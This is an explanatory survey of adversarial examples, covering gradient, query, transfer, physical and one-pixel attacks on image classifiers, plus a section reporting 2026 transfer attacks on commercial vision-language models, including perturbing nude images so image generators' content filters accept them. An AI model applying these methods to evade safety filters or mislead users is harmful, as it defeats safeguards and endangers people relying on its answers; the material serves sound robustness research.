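# Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks: Small and Single-Pixel Attacks, Adversarial Training, and Why It Does Not Guarantee Robustness

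## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a neural network give a wrong answer. In the usual demonstration, a network labels a photograph correctly, an attacker alters the pixels by amounts that a person can hardly see, and the network labels the altered copy as something unrelated. In the extreme case, changing one pixel is enough. Speech recognisers, malware detectors and language systems have the same weakness, but researchers have worked out the definitions, attacks and proofs most precisely for image classifiers.

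The main defence, adversarial training, trains a network on attacked inputs. Even if the network then withstands every attack its developers try, an attack that nobody has tried may still succeed. Only a proof that no permitted change can alter its answer can show that the network is safe.

### Images, scores and gradients

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour image has three per pixel, for red, green and blue, and researchers usually scale them to run from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset for testing defences, contains photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used the 2012 version of ImageNet, a far larger dataset of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Much of the early work used MNIST, a set of greyscale images of handwritten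 digits, 28 by 28 pixels each.

A classifier is a function that turns such a list into one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. In a neural network, the function is a stack of layers. *A decade of adversarial examples* (Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov, 2025) describes the basic design, in which each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. Training chooses the weights using a loss, a number that is large when the scores favour a wrong class and small when they favour the right one. The backpropagation algorithm works from the output back through the layers to compute the gradient of the loss, which gives how fast the loss rises or falls as each weight changes. Training then shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss.

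The same calculation works with the weights held fixed and the pixels as the variables. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input has one entry for each pixel value in the image. If the entry for one pixel value is 0.5, raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.005. An attacker who has this gradient knows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to increase the loss.

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and how close an answer is to changing depends on it. If a photograph of a cat gets 4.1 for cat, 3.6 for dog and less for everything else, the margin is 0.5. When the margin is negative, the answer is wrong. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) describe the attacker's aim as reducing the margin as far as the constraints on the attack allow.

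### The allowed set

Let x be an input with true label y, and let f(x) be the network's answer. The attacker may replace x with any x′ from an allowed set, usually every valid image within some distance ε of x, written D(x, x′) ≤ ε. Then x′ is an adversarial example if f(x) = y, f(x′) ≠ y, and y is still the right label for x′. The difference between x′ and x is the perturbation, and ε is the perturbation budget. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give essentially this definition in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, but they assume the last condition holds because changes within the budget are supposed to be too small to alter the true class.

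The allowed set is part of a threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the network. Carlini and colleagues insist on a threat model because, without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. It is trivially false if the attacker has no limits, because they can replace the photograph with a different one.

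Three distances dominate the literature. The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any single value. The l2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change: square every difference, add the squares, take the root. The l0 distance is the number of pixels changed, however much each one changes; for it the budget is a whole number, k. A grey image of nine pixels, with a bright diagonal stroke on a dark ground, is enough to show how far they disagree:

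```
0.2  0.2  0.9
0.2  0.9  0.2
0.9  0.2  0.2
```

| Change | l-infinity | l2 | l0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or subtract 0.1 at every pixel | 0.1 | 0.3 | 9 |
| Raise the top left pixel from 0.2 to 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Move the stroke one pixel to the right, filling the gap with 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.57 | 5 |

An l-infinity budget of 0.1 allows only the faint overall noise in the table, and an l0 budget of one pixel allows only the bright corner. Shifting the stroke is a large change by every measure, although a person would call it the same stroke. Similarly, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that moving a whole real photograph by one pixel is a subtle change to the eye but a large one in any of these distances.

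These distance measures differ more on larger images. On CIFAR-10, a common l-infinity budget is 8/255, or about 0.03. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by that amount gives an l2 length of 1.74, while turning a single black pixel white gives 1.73. The two changes are practically equal under l2, but the single-pixel change is about 32 times larger under l-infinity and 1,024 times smaller under l0. A robustness figure therefore means very little without its distance and budget.

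### Attackers and accuracy

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only if the network gives the specific wrong answer the attacker chose, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's weights and can compute the gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the network's outputs, or not even those. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) uses four levels of access, from white-box through gray-box and black-box to no-box. Most evaluations assume white-box access because it permits the strongest attacks. Carlini and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography as a further reason, which is that a designer should assume the enemy knows how the system works. A network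 that truly withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but the reverse does not hold.

This gives three measures of accuracy. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 unaltered test images correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90 percent. If attacks within the budget break 40 of those 90, its tested robust accuracy is 50 percent. If 30 of the surviving 50 images have been proved safe against every change within the budget, its certified accuracy is 30 percent. The other 20 images have neither a successful attack nor a proof of safety. The true share of images that are safe within the budget is therefore between 30 and 50 percent, and computing it exactly is usually infeasible for large networks.

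Published figures for robust accuracy are nearly always either tested or certified. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, run a public leaderboard of more than 120 networks and measure tested robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed collection of white-box and black-box attacks. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, cite an MNIST network with a certified robust accuracy of 87 percent at an l-infinity budget of 0.4. This means that for 87 percent of the test digits, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel can move the network's answer away from the test label.

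### Failures of other kinds

An adversarial perturbation is easily confused with random noise, but it causes errors because of its direction, much more than its size. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reduced a small MNIST network's accuracy to zero with changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square, on a scale from 0 to 1). Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on the same images. Even with noise of size 1, which made the digits hardly readable, the network was still 51 percent accurate. Testing with random noise is therefore weak evidence that a network can resist attacks. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1 percent chance of catching a failure.

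Natural distribution shift is a difference between the training data and the data a network meets in use, such as fog on a road that the training photographs showed only in sunshine. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes adversarial examples from this kind of shift by the presence of an adversary. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) had already stated the difference more precisely, noting that learning methods that handle drift let the data change over time but do not let the change depend on the classifier itself. An adversary can use the network's gradient to choose how to change an image, whereas fog forms independently of the network.

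A network can confidently label an image that shows no recognizable object. This is a real failure, but the definition of an adversarial example does not cover it, because there is no original image to measure a change from and no true label among the network's classes. Nguyen and colleagues made such images with an evolutionary algorithm, keeping the variants that scored highest for some class in each round. The images look like static or abstract patterns, but an MNIST network classified many of them as digits with 99.99 percent confidence.

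Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the training data so that the trained network is faulty. Biggio and Roli describe a variant called a backdoor, in which the network classifies a stop sign bearing a chosen mark as a speed limit sign. At test time this can resemble an adversarial example, but the attacker created the weakness during training, whereas an adversarial example exploits one that ordinary training left behind.

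### Hard cases

A change to an image can alter its true label. Tramèr and colleagues show a handwritten 3 that becomes a 5 after changes to only 20 pixels. A network that still labels it "3" passes a robustness test but is wrong. They also altered digits within the certified MNIST network's budget of 0.4 and asked people to label them. The network's labels matched people's on 60 percent of the digits altered by a program and 12 percent of those the researchers altered by hand. The proof was valid, but the budget was wide enough to turn one digit into another. A budget of 0.4 is enormous, and the researchers chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which networks had become robust to such large changes. The worry is much smaller at 8/255 on a colour photograph. Still, the result shows that the fixed distance is only a proxy for the condition that the right answer stays the same.

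A stop sign with a clearly visible sticker on it can still be an adversarial example, because any driver would still recognize the sign and the definition doesn't require the change to be invisible. Whether it counts depends on the threat model. It counts if the attacker may repaint a patch of that size, but not under an l-infinity limit of 8/255. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers were restricted to undetectable changes and found no compelling case. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign, for example, can put a bag over it or knock it down.

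This criticism of security claims seems right, and Carlini and colleagues, who share a co-author with that paper in Ian Goodfellow, concede that small-change threat models match real threats poorly. They still defend testing against small changes, because a network that fails this test will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers too. They consider the test worth passing, even though passing it proves little about real-world security.

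The last case is an input that the network already got wrong. Carlini and colleagues note that conventions vary. Many papers require the original answer to be correct, as the definition above does, while some count any change of answer. The choice affects how to read the results. In the earlier example, the attacks succeeded on 40 of the 90 correctly classified images, a success rate of 44 percent. Tested robust accuracy was 50 percent, because it is measured over all 100 images and the ten original mistakes count as failures without any attack.

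### From spam filters to deep networks

This research began with email spam. Tekeste and colleagues call it a widespread misconception that it began in 2014, when the work on deep networks became widely known. Spammers had learned to slip innocent words into their messages and to break up suspicious ones with punctuation. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues modelled this as a game in which the spammer incurs a penalty for every alteration, and they computed the set of alterations with the smallest total penalty that would get a message past a standard filter. They also built a filter that accounted for this strategy, and in their experiments it did far better than the standard one. Their model assumed that the spammer knew the filter completely. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called that assumption unrealistic and gave efficient methods for learning enough about a linear filter to defeat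 it.

Biggio and Roli argue that a detector of malicious PDF files, published in 2013, resisted its designers' attacks because those attacks were too simple for it. Even the most aggressive one succeeded on only 0.025 percent of malicious files, but it was suited to linear classifiers, which add up weighted evidence. The designers credited the detector's nonlinearity, in line with the hope that more complicated classifiers would be harder to fool.

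The same year, Biggio, Corona and colleagues used the gradient instead in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. They made a classifier misclassify a 3 as a 7, and they got malicious PDF files past several kinds of detector. Against a linear detector, adding five to ten keywords to a file almost always evaded detection. An attacker without access to the detector did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files. Neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool, because their gradients were close to zero over large regions and the attack stalled there. The attack no longer stalled once the researchers added a term that steered the search towards files resembling harmless ones.

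To understand what deep networks learn, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify an image. According to Biggio and Roli, the team expected the background or the object to be visibly altered. Instead, they found that an almost imperceptible change was enough for every image they tried, on every network they studied. In one set of altered images, AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, labels every image an ostrich. They named these altered images "adversarial examples".

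They also tested whether the effect was specific to one network's training. They split the MNIST training images into two non-overlapping halves, trained a network on each, and showed the second network the adversarial examples made for the first. With the perturbations at their original size, the second network misclassified 5.9 percent of the examples, compared with 2.4 percent of images with random noise of similar strength. With the perturbations enlarged to an average change of 0.1 per pixel, it misclassified 43 percent, compared with 2.7 percent for noise of that size.

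## How adversarial examples are found

A threat model turns the search for an adversarial example into an optimisation problem. The image x, its label y and the network's weights stay fixed, and the attacker chooses the perturbation δ. Under an l-infinity budget, and with L for the loss, the task is:

maximise L(x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i and x + δ a valid image

The attacker can also look for the smallest δ that makes the answer wrong. The first version suits a test at a stated budget, and the second estimates how far each image lies from an error. Both are usually infeasible to solve exactly for a large network because the loss has many separate peaks, so practical attacks use a good approximation.

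### One step along the gradient

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), treats the loss as if it were a straight-line function of the pixels. If g is the gradient of the loss at x, then for a small perturbation

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

The l-infinity limit restricts each δᵢ separately, so the attacker can maximise each term separately. The largest possible value of gᵢδᵢ is ε|gᵢ|, which the attacker gets by moving that pixel value the full distance ε, upwards if gᵢ is positive and downwards if it is negative. The whole attack is therefore one line:

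x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the chosen wrong class and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

Small changes to an image have a much larger effect when they all push the margin in the same direction, as a linear example shows. Suppose the margin of a CIFAR-10 photograph were a weighted sum of its 3,072 values, with weights averaging 0.01 in absolute size. An attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 moves each one by the full amount against the sign of its weight. Each move lowers the margin by only about 0.0003, but together they lower it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If the attacker picks the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical total is √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017, assuming weights of equal size. A margin of 0.5 would therefore fall to −0.46 after the aligned change but stay within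 a few hundredths of 0.5 after the random one.

The aligned change is about 55 times as effective here, the square root of 3,072. The advantage grows with image size and is more than 500 times for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks. The sum is an approximation for a deep network, because such a network is only roughly linear.

Even so, the approximation was very effective. Goodfellow and colleagues first attacked a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, for which the method is exact, and raised its error rate from 1.6 to 99 percent with a budget of 0.25. At the same budget, a neural network misclassified 89.4 percent of altered MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 percent in its wrong answers. Their best-known example is a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled a gibbon after a change of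 about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

The method needs white-box access and assumes that the loss stays close to linear across the whole perturbation budget. Akhtar and Mian's 2018 survey, *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, cites a measurement on ImageNet in which the error rate stayed at around 63 to 69 percent for budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. Making the budget sixteen times larger barely helped the attacker, probably because a single long step overshoots where the loss curves.

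### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. Under an l-infinity limit it works as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the allowed set, by adding to each pixel value a random amount between −ε and ε.
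2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, and move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the allowed set. Any value more than ε from the original returns to that limit, and any value outside the range 0 to 1 returns to that range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
5. Restart from other random points, and count the attack as a success if any run changes the answer.

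For example, a pixel that starts at 0.500 with a budget of 8/255 can rise to at most 0.531. If it has reached 0.528 and the next step of 2/255 takes it to 0.536, the projection brings it back to 0.531.

PGD also needs white-box access. It doesn't require the loss to be linear across the whole allowed set, but it does rely on the gradient leading uphill to a peak nearly as high as any other. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended far apart, yet their final losses were close together, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but conceded that the experiment could not rule out isolated higher peaks.

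Attacks that used more computation caused more errors. A CIFAR-10 network trained to resist attacks at 8/255 correctly classified 87.3 percent of clean test images. Its accuracy fell to 56.1 percent under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0 percent under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8 percent under twenty steps. On a similarly trained MNIST network at a budget of 0.3, accuracy was 95.6 percent under the single-step attack and 89.3 percent under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

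### The smallest change

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, worked on the second version of the problem, in which the attacker wants a particular wrong class t at the lowest cost. "The answer must be t" is an awkward condition for gradient methods, because an answer either changes or does not. They replaced it with a quantity that varies smoothly enough to follow:

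minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ)

D is the size of the change. The function f is the highest score of any class other than t, minus the score of t, and it is zero once t has the highest score. The constant c sets the weight of f relative to D. In tests on MNIST, values of c below 0.1 rarely produced a successful attack, while values above 1 always did but altered the image more than necessary. The attack therefore searches for the smallest c that works. In the researchers' comparison of methods, it tried 20 values of c for each image and took 10,000 gradient steps for each value, whereas the fast gradient sign method takes a single step.

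Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices of f, and the worst needed changes to the image about three times as large as the best. The worst was cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which earlier attacks had favoured. It depends on the network's probabilities, which barely change near a confidently classified image. Its average gradient there was about one millionth, compared with one half near the closest adversarial example, so no single value of c suited the whole search. The raw scores that the network converts to probabilities change much more evenly.

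Carlini and Wagner tested their attacks against defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network to reproduce the softened probabilities of a first. Earlier attacks had succeeded 95 percent of the time on ordinary networks and 0.5 percent of the time on distilled ones. The new attacks, in versions for l2, l-infinity and l0 limits, succeeded on every image tested. In one case on ImageNet, changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value was enough to change the classification. The attacks require white-box access and a lot of computing time. They can also get stuck in a local minimum, so the smallest change they find may not be the smallest that exists.

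### Attacks without gradients

Companies rarely publish the weights of their commercial systems, but an attacker can often send a system images and study its outputs. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide these query attacks into those that use scores and those that use only the final label.

An attacker who can see the model's scores can raise one pixel value slightly, query the model again, and use the change in the score to estimate that entry of the gradient. Doing this for every value of a CIFAR-10 image takes more than 3,000 queries for a single gradient. Methods that need fewer queries estimate the gradient from a few random directions, or try random changes and keep those that lower the margin. Square Attack, a component of AutoAttack, uses random changes in this way.

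The Boundary Attack uses only the labels that the system returns. It starts from an image that the system labels differently from the original, such as a picture of something else. It then moves this image towards the original in small steps, rejecting any step that brings back the correct label. The result is an image close to the original that the system still misclassifies. Both kinds of attack work only if the system's owner allows a long series of nearly identical queries.

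A transfer attack requires no queries to the target network. The attacker makes an adversarial example on a network they have, called a surrogate, and sends it to the target. This works because separately trained networks share many of their errors, as Szegedy and colleagues found on MNIST.

Transfer is weaker than a direct attack, and how much weaker depends on the surrogate. Mądry and colleagues attacked their CIFAR-10 network with seven-step PGD examples made on other networks. Examples from a copy trained independently with the same attack-resistant method cut accuracy from 87.3 to 64.2 percent, compared with 50.0 percent for the direct attack. Examples from a copy with ordinary training cut it only to 86.0 percent. Transfer also improves when the attack requires the wrong class to lead by a wide margin on the surrogate. Examples that Carlini and Wagner made this way on an ordinary network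 also fooled the distilled one.

### One change for many images, and printed objects

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each image. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) presents a method for finding a single pattern that changes a network's answer on almost any photograph. The method goes through a set of images and adjusts the pattern whenever it fails to change an answer. With an l-infinity budget of 10/255, the pattern computed for each network changed its labels for 78 to 94 percent of new ImageNet photographs. An attacker can compute such a pattern once and add it to any picture without further access to the network.

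An attack on a physical object has to work despite changes in distance, angle and lighting, which all alter the pixels the camera records. A perturbation tuned to one photograph may fail in the next. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) maximised the average success over many simulated views of the object. They 3D-printed a toy turtle with the resulting pattern and photographed it 100 times from different positions. An ImageNet classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs and a turtle in 2.

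Physical attacks can also target systems other than classifiers. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) reports that black-and-white stripes can make a vehicle or robot misjudge its distance from an obstacle, because repeated patterns cause errors in the software that estimates depth from camera images. Anyone nearby would notice the stripes, but as with the stop sign under a bag, physical attacks seldom need to be invisible.

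### Attacks on deployed vision-language models

Invisibility matters more when a person looks at a picture and also relies on a model's answer about it. Vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text, have made this common. People ask chatbots whether a news photograph is real, whether a mushroom is edible or which watch to buy. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues tested whether old attack methods work on such systems. They deliberately invented no new algorithm, to see how much an attacker could do with the simplest tools.

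The researchers used several public versions of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, as surrogates. CLIP turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and pictures with similar content get similar embeddings. The researchers chose a source image, which people would see, and a target image or phrase. They then used PGD to alter the source image so that its embedding moved close to the target's, usually within an l-infinity budget of 8/255. They sent the altered images to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.2, models from Google's Gemini 3 family and others, without using any of these models' weights.

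The largest tests targeted identity recognition and content filters. To test identity recognition, the team took photographs of ten public figures and perturbed each photograph towards each of the other nine people. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 decline to name people in pictures, so the team ran this test on four other models. To test the filters, the team took pictures that image generators normally refuse to edit, perturbed them towards harmless pictures, and submitted them.

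| Test | Perturbed images | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Model names the particular wrong person the attacker chose | 90 | 22% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 54% (Grok 4.2) |
| Model fails to name the right person | 90 | 84% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to 96% (Grok 4.2 and Llama 4 Maverick) |
| Generator accepts a nude image perturbed towards a teddy bear | 50 | 70% (Gemini 3 Pro Image) to 92% (GPT-5.4 Image 2) |
| Generator accepts a nude image perturbed towards a doll | 50 | 94% (Gemini 3 Pro Image) to 100% (Grok Imagine) |
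| Generator accepts a public figure perturbed towards an invented face | 100 | 86% (Gemini 3 Pro Image) |

The filter results are more convincing because the generators had refused all the original pictures. In the identity test, hiding a person was much easier than turning them into a specific other person.

Smaller case studies covered advice and shopping. In one, the researchers perturbed a picture of an acne drug that causes birth defects towards a prenatal supplement. Five of the six models called the drug safe in pregnancy in all five trials, while the sixth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, recognised it and gave a warning. In another, the researchers perturbed a picture of a cheap watch towards a Rolex, and all the models tested recommended it over a better watch.

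Another experiment is harder to interpret. The team perturbed eight famous news photographs, including the moon landing, towards the phrase "fake news" and asked six models whether the pictures were authentic. The share of trials in which a model called them fake ranged from 37.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 100 percent for Gemini 3 Pro Image. Because the pictures really had been altered, a model could have called them fake after detecting the perturbation, even if the phrase itself had no effect.

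### A failure of perception

Zhang and colleagues describe these attacks as a failure of perception and not of alignment, the training that makes a model honest, helpful and unwilling to assist with harm. A jailbreak gets a model to break its rules, and a prompt injection makes it follow a third party's instructions. Here, the model follows its rules and answers honestly, but it has misread the image. If it mistakes the acne drug for a vitamin supplement, "safe" is an honest answer. More training in honesty or refusal would not help, because the model already behaves as it was trained to. The attack also depends on this good behaviour, because nobody would trust answers from a model known to lie.

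The researchers planned their attacks by asking what an honest model would answer if someone secretly replaced the whole picture. This also shows the method's limits, because no picture will make an honest model with web access name a living person when a user asks who died today. An attacker who writes the question can sometimes get round this. The team took a headline about the death of an unnamed billionaire, perturbed it towards a photograph of Elon Musk and asked Grok who it was. Grok answered "Elon Musk", which correctly identified the man in the photograph but, next to the headline, falsely implied that he had died.

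Side-by-side comparisons support the researchers' account. Given a picture of a woman and a copy perturbed towards a man, Claude Opus 4.6 described two people of different genders, and Grok and ChatGPT also answered that the two pictures did not show the same person. The filter tests complicate this account, because the image generators that accepted a disguised picture mostly drew the original subject, not the target. The researchers suggest that the part of the system that decides whether to accept a request relies on the embedding, while the part that draws uses the visible content, so the perturbation would mislead only the first part. The platform still produces the same prohibited image as it would after a jailbreak, but it needs a different remedy.

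The attacks had weaknesses. With the budget halved to 4/255, almost every attempt to pass one public figure off as another failed. Pictures with prominent text were harder to attack because the models could still read it, and the drug packages needed a budget of 32/255. Long answers sometimes revealed the attack by naming the target. The perturbations were also faintly visible in many of the pictures, so an attentive user might notice them. However, an attacker can try many variants in private and publish only one that works, so a 22 percent success rate is less reassuring than it sounds.

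### Tests on newer models

Stronger transfer attacks followed within months. In September 2026, Nie and colleagues reported an average success rate of 77.1 percent on ten commercial models, again using only CLIP models as surrogates. Two earlier attacks with the same surrogates averaged 36.2 and 44.0 percent. The gain came largely from matching the target at several of CLIP's late layers as well as its final output. Letting the models reason for longer did not reliably protect them and sometimes made the error worse.

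Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, ran a different attack on newer models in August 2026. They used 1,000 pairs of source and target images and asked each model for a short description. An attack counted as a success if another model, GPT-4o, judged the description close enough to that of the target. The table sets the results beside those for the same companies' earlier models:

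| Company | Earlier model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 70% | GPT-5.6, three versions: 56%, 60% and 61% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8: 82% | Claude Opus 5: 76% |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 78% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 81% |

The newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were somewhat harder to fool, but Google's was not, and none came close to withstanding the attack. These rates are not comparable with those of Zhang and colleagues, because the perturbation budget was twice as large, at 16/255, and getting a model to describe the wrong subject is a less strict test than getting it to name a particular person.

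Not every transfer attack works on commercial systems. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) notes that direct transfer is less effective there because the hidden model differs more from the surrogate. Jia and colleagues found the same with older methods, two of which succeeded less than 1 percent of the time on average against six commercial models. Attackers can also combine transfer with queries. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) does this by using the target model's replies to guide the search. In one of its examples, three commercial models describe a perturbed image of a panda as a dog.

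Filtering an image before the model receives it is only a partial defense. Jia and colleagues tested six filters, from JPEG compression to a neural network trained to remove perturbations, on 100 image pairs per model. Their attack succeeded 85.5 percent of the time without a filter, 80.3 percent with JPEG compression, and 58.7 percent with the most effective filter, a trained network called DISCO.

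## Changing a single pixel

Most of the attacks described so far change every pixel value slightly. In a few-pixel attack, the attacker may instead pick any k pixels and set each one to any valid colour, but must leave the rest of the image unchanged. This limit is an l0 budget of k.

With so few values to change, the attacker cannot rely on thousands of small effects adding up. In the linear example above, moving all three values of one pixel across their full range would lower the margin by only about 0.03, while the small change to the whole image lowers it by 0.96. A one-pixel attack therefore works only if the margin is already tiny or the network is far more sensitive to some pixels than to the average pixel.

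### The search space

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and each can take 16,777,216 colours (256 levels each of red, green and blue). Changing one pixel can therefore produce about 17.2 billion versions of the image. A computer that tested 10,000 versions per second would need about 20 days to test them all. Changing five pixels can produce about 10⁴⁹ versions.

Two simplifications make a complete search practical. One is to try only the eight extreme colours, in which red, green and blue are each either zero or at full strength. This leaves 8,192 candidates for a CIFAR-10 image and 401,408 for a 224-by-224 ImageNet image, but it can miss an attack that needs a colour in between. The other is to use small greyscale images, such as MNIST digits, which each have only 200,704 one-pixel versions. *AESOP* (2023) presents an exhaustive search and applies it to 10,000 MNIST test images. One well-trained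 network misclassified 0.22 percent of the clean images, and its one-pixel error rate was 2.16 percent.

*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) describes the set of allowed images as a collection of thin slices through the space of all images. For a greyscale image of three pixels, a one-pixel change moves the image along one of three perpendicular lines, and a two-pixel change moves it within one of three planes. An attack cannot move gradually from changing one pixel to changing another, because the image halfway between has two changed pixels. This makes gradient methods such as PGD hard to apply directly.

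### Differential evolution

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016), in *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, had already tried changing one randomly chosen pixel by a large amount. On small images, a few tries were often enough to fool a network. They started from this to develop an attack on about 30 pixels but, according to Su and colleagues, did not systematically measure how often one pixel is enough.

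Su and colleagues searched with differential evolution, a method that keeps a population of candidate solutions and combines them to make new ones. It needs the probability that the network assigns to each class but no gradient, so the attack is a black-box one. Against a chosen wrong class, it works as follows:

1. Write each candidate as five numbers, which are the column and row of the pixel and its new red, green and blue values.
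2. Create 400 candidates at random. The positions are spread evenly over the image, and the colour values come from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127.
3. Apply each candidate to the image and record the network's probability for the target class.
4. Make 400 children, each by combining three randomly chosen candidates.
5. Compare each child with the candidate that holds the same place in the population, and keep whichever gives the target class the higher probability.
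6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 for up to 100 generations, stopping early if the target class passes 50 percent.

For ImageNet, the researchers ran an untargeted version of the attack, which lowers the probability of the true class and stops early once that probability falls below 5 percent. The attack counts as a success if another class ends up more probable than the true one.

Each full run tests about 40,000 candidates, or one in 430,000 of the possible one-pixel changes to a CIFAR-10 image. The comparison in step 5 keeps the population varied because a good candidate replaces only its own counterpart.

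The standard formula for a child in step 4, with a, b and c as the three chosen candidates, is

child = a + F(b − c)

Su and colleagues set the scale F to 0.5. If the three candidates have their pixels in columns 10, 14 and 12, the child's pixel is in column 10 + 0.5 × (14 − 12) = 11. The same rule gives its row and colours. Because the steps depend on the differences between candidates, they are long while the candidates are scattered and shrink as the candidates gather around a promising pixel.

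The paper prints this formula with a plus sign, as a + F(b + c), which is almost certainly a misprint. The plus sign would make the column in the example 23. It would also make the first children average 33, just beyond the edge of the image, because positions in a CIFAR-10 image run from 1 to 32 and average 16.5. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2018), a follow-up by the same researchers, repeats the plus sign but describes the term as the difference between two individuals. *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* (Botocan, Meier and Dolamic, 2024) uses a minus sign in its version of the attack.

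Many forms of differential evolution also use crossover, which copies some of the old candidate's numbers into the child. The 2017 attack leaves this out. In the follow-up, Su and colleagues tested crossover on a five-pixel attack and found almost no difference. The success rate was 72.1 percent with crossover and 72.3 percent with it practically switched off. They suggest that a position and a colour are effective only together, so combining one candidate's position with another's colour does not help.

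### How often one pixel is enough

Su and colleagues attacked three convolutional networks, in which each value in a layer depends on a small window of the previous layer. Their main test used a version of CIFAR-10 from the machine-learning competition website Kaggle. Its 300,000 test images include rotated, clipped and blurred pictures and some with random bad pixels. For each network, they took 500 images and tried to make the network misclassify each one as each of the nine wrong classes. They counted an untargeted success if any of the nine attacks worked. They later tested 500 images from the original CIFAR-10 test set, using only images that the networks classified correctly.

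| Network | One-pixel attack, Kaggle images | Random search, Kaggle images | One-pixel attack, original images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Convolutional Network | 68.7% | 49.7% | 22.6% |
| Network in Network | 72.9% | 41.7% | 35.2% |
| VGG16 | 63.5% | 15.6% | 31.4% |

The success rates on the Kaggle images are two to three times as high as those on the original images. One reason is that the Kaggle test included images that the networks already got wrong, about 12 to 15 percent of the total. Those images account for only part of the gap, because even if every one of them counted as a success, the attack would still have fooled the All Convolutional Network on about 64 percent of the images it got right. Su and colleagues suggest that the networks were harder to fool on the original images because they were more accurate and more confident on those cleaner images. They also changed two of the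 networks slightly between the tests and shortened the search to save time on the targeted attacks.

The original-image results show better than the Kaggle results how often one pixel turns a right answer into a wrong one. They average about 30 percent, with confidence between 54 and 60 percent. The paper's abstract leads with the Kaggle average of 68.4 percent. An earlier version had a higher headline figure, which the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* quotes as 70.97 percent, with an average confidence of 97.47 percent in the wrong answers.

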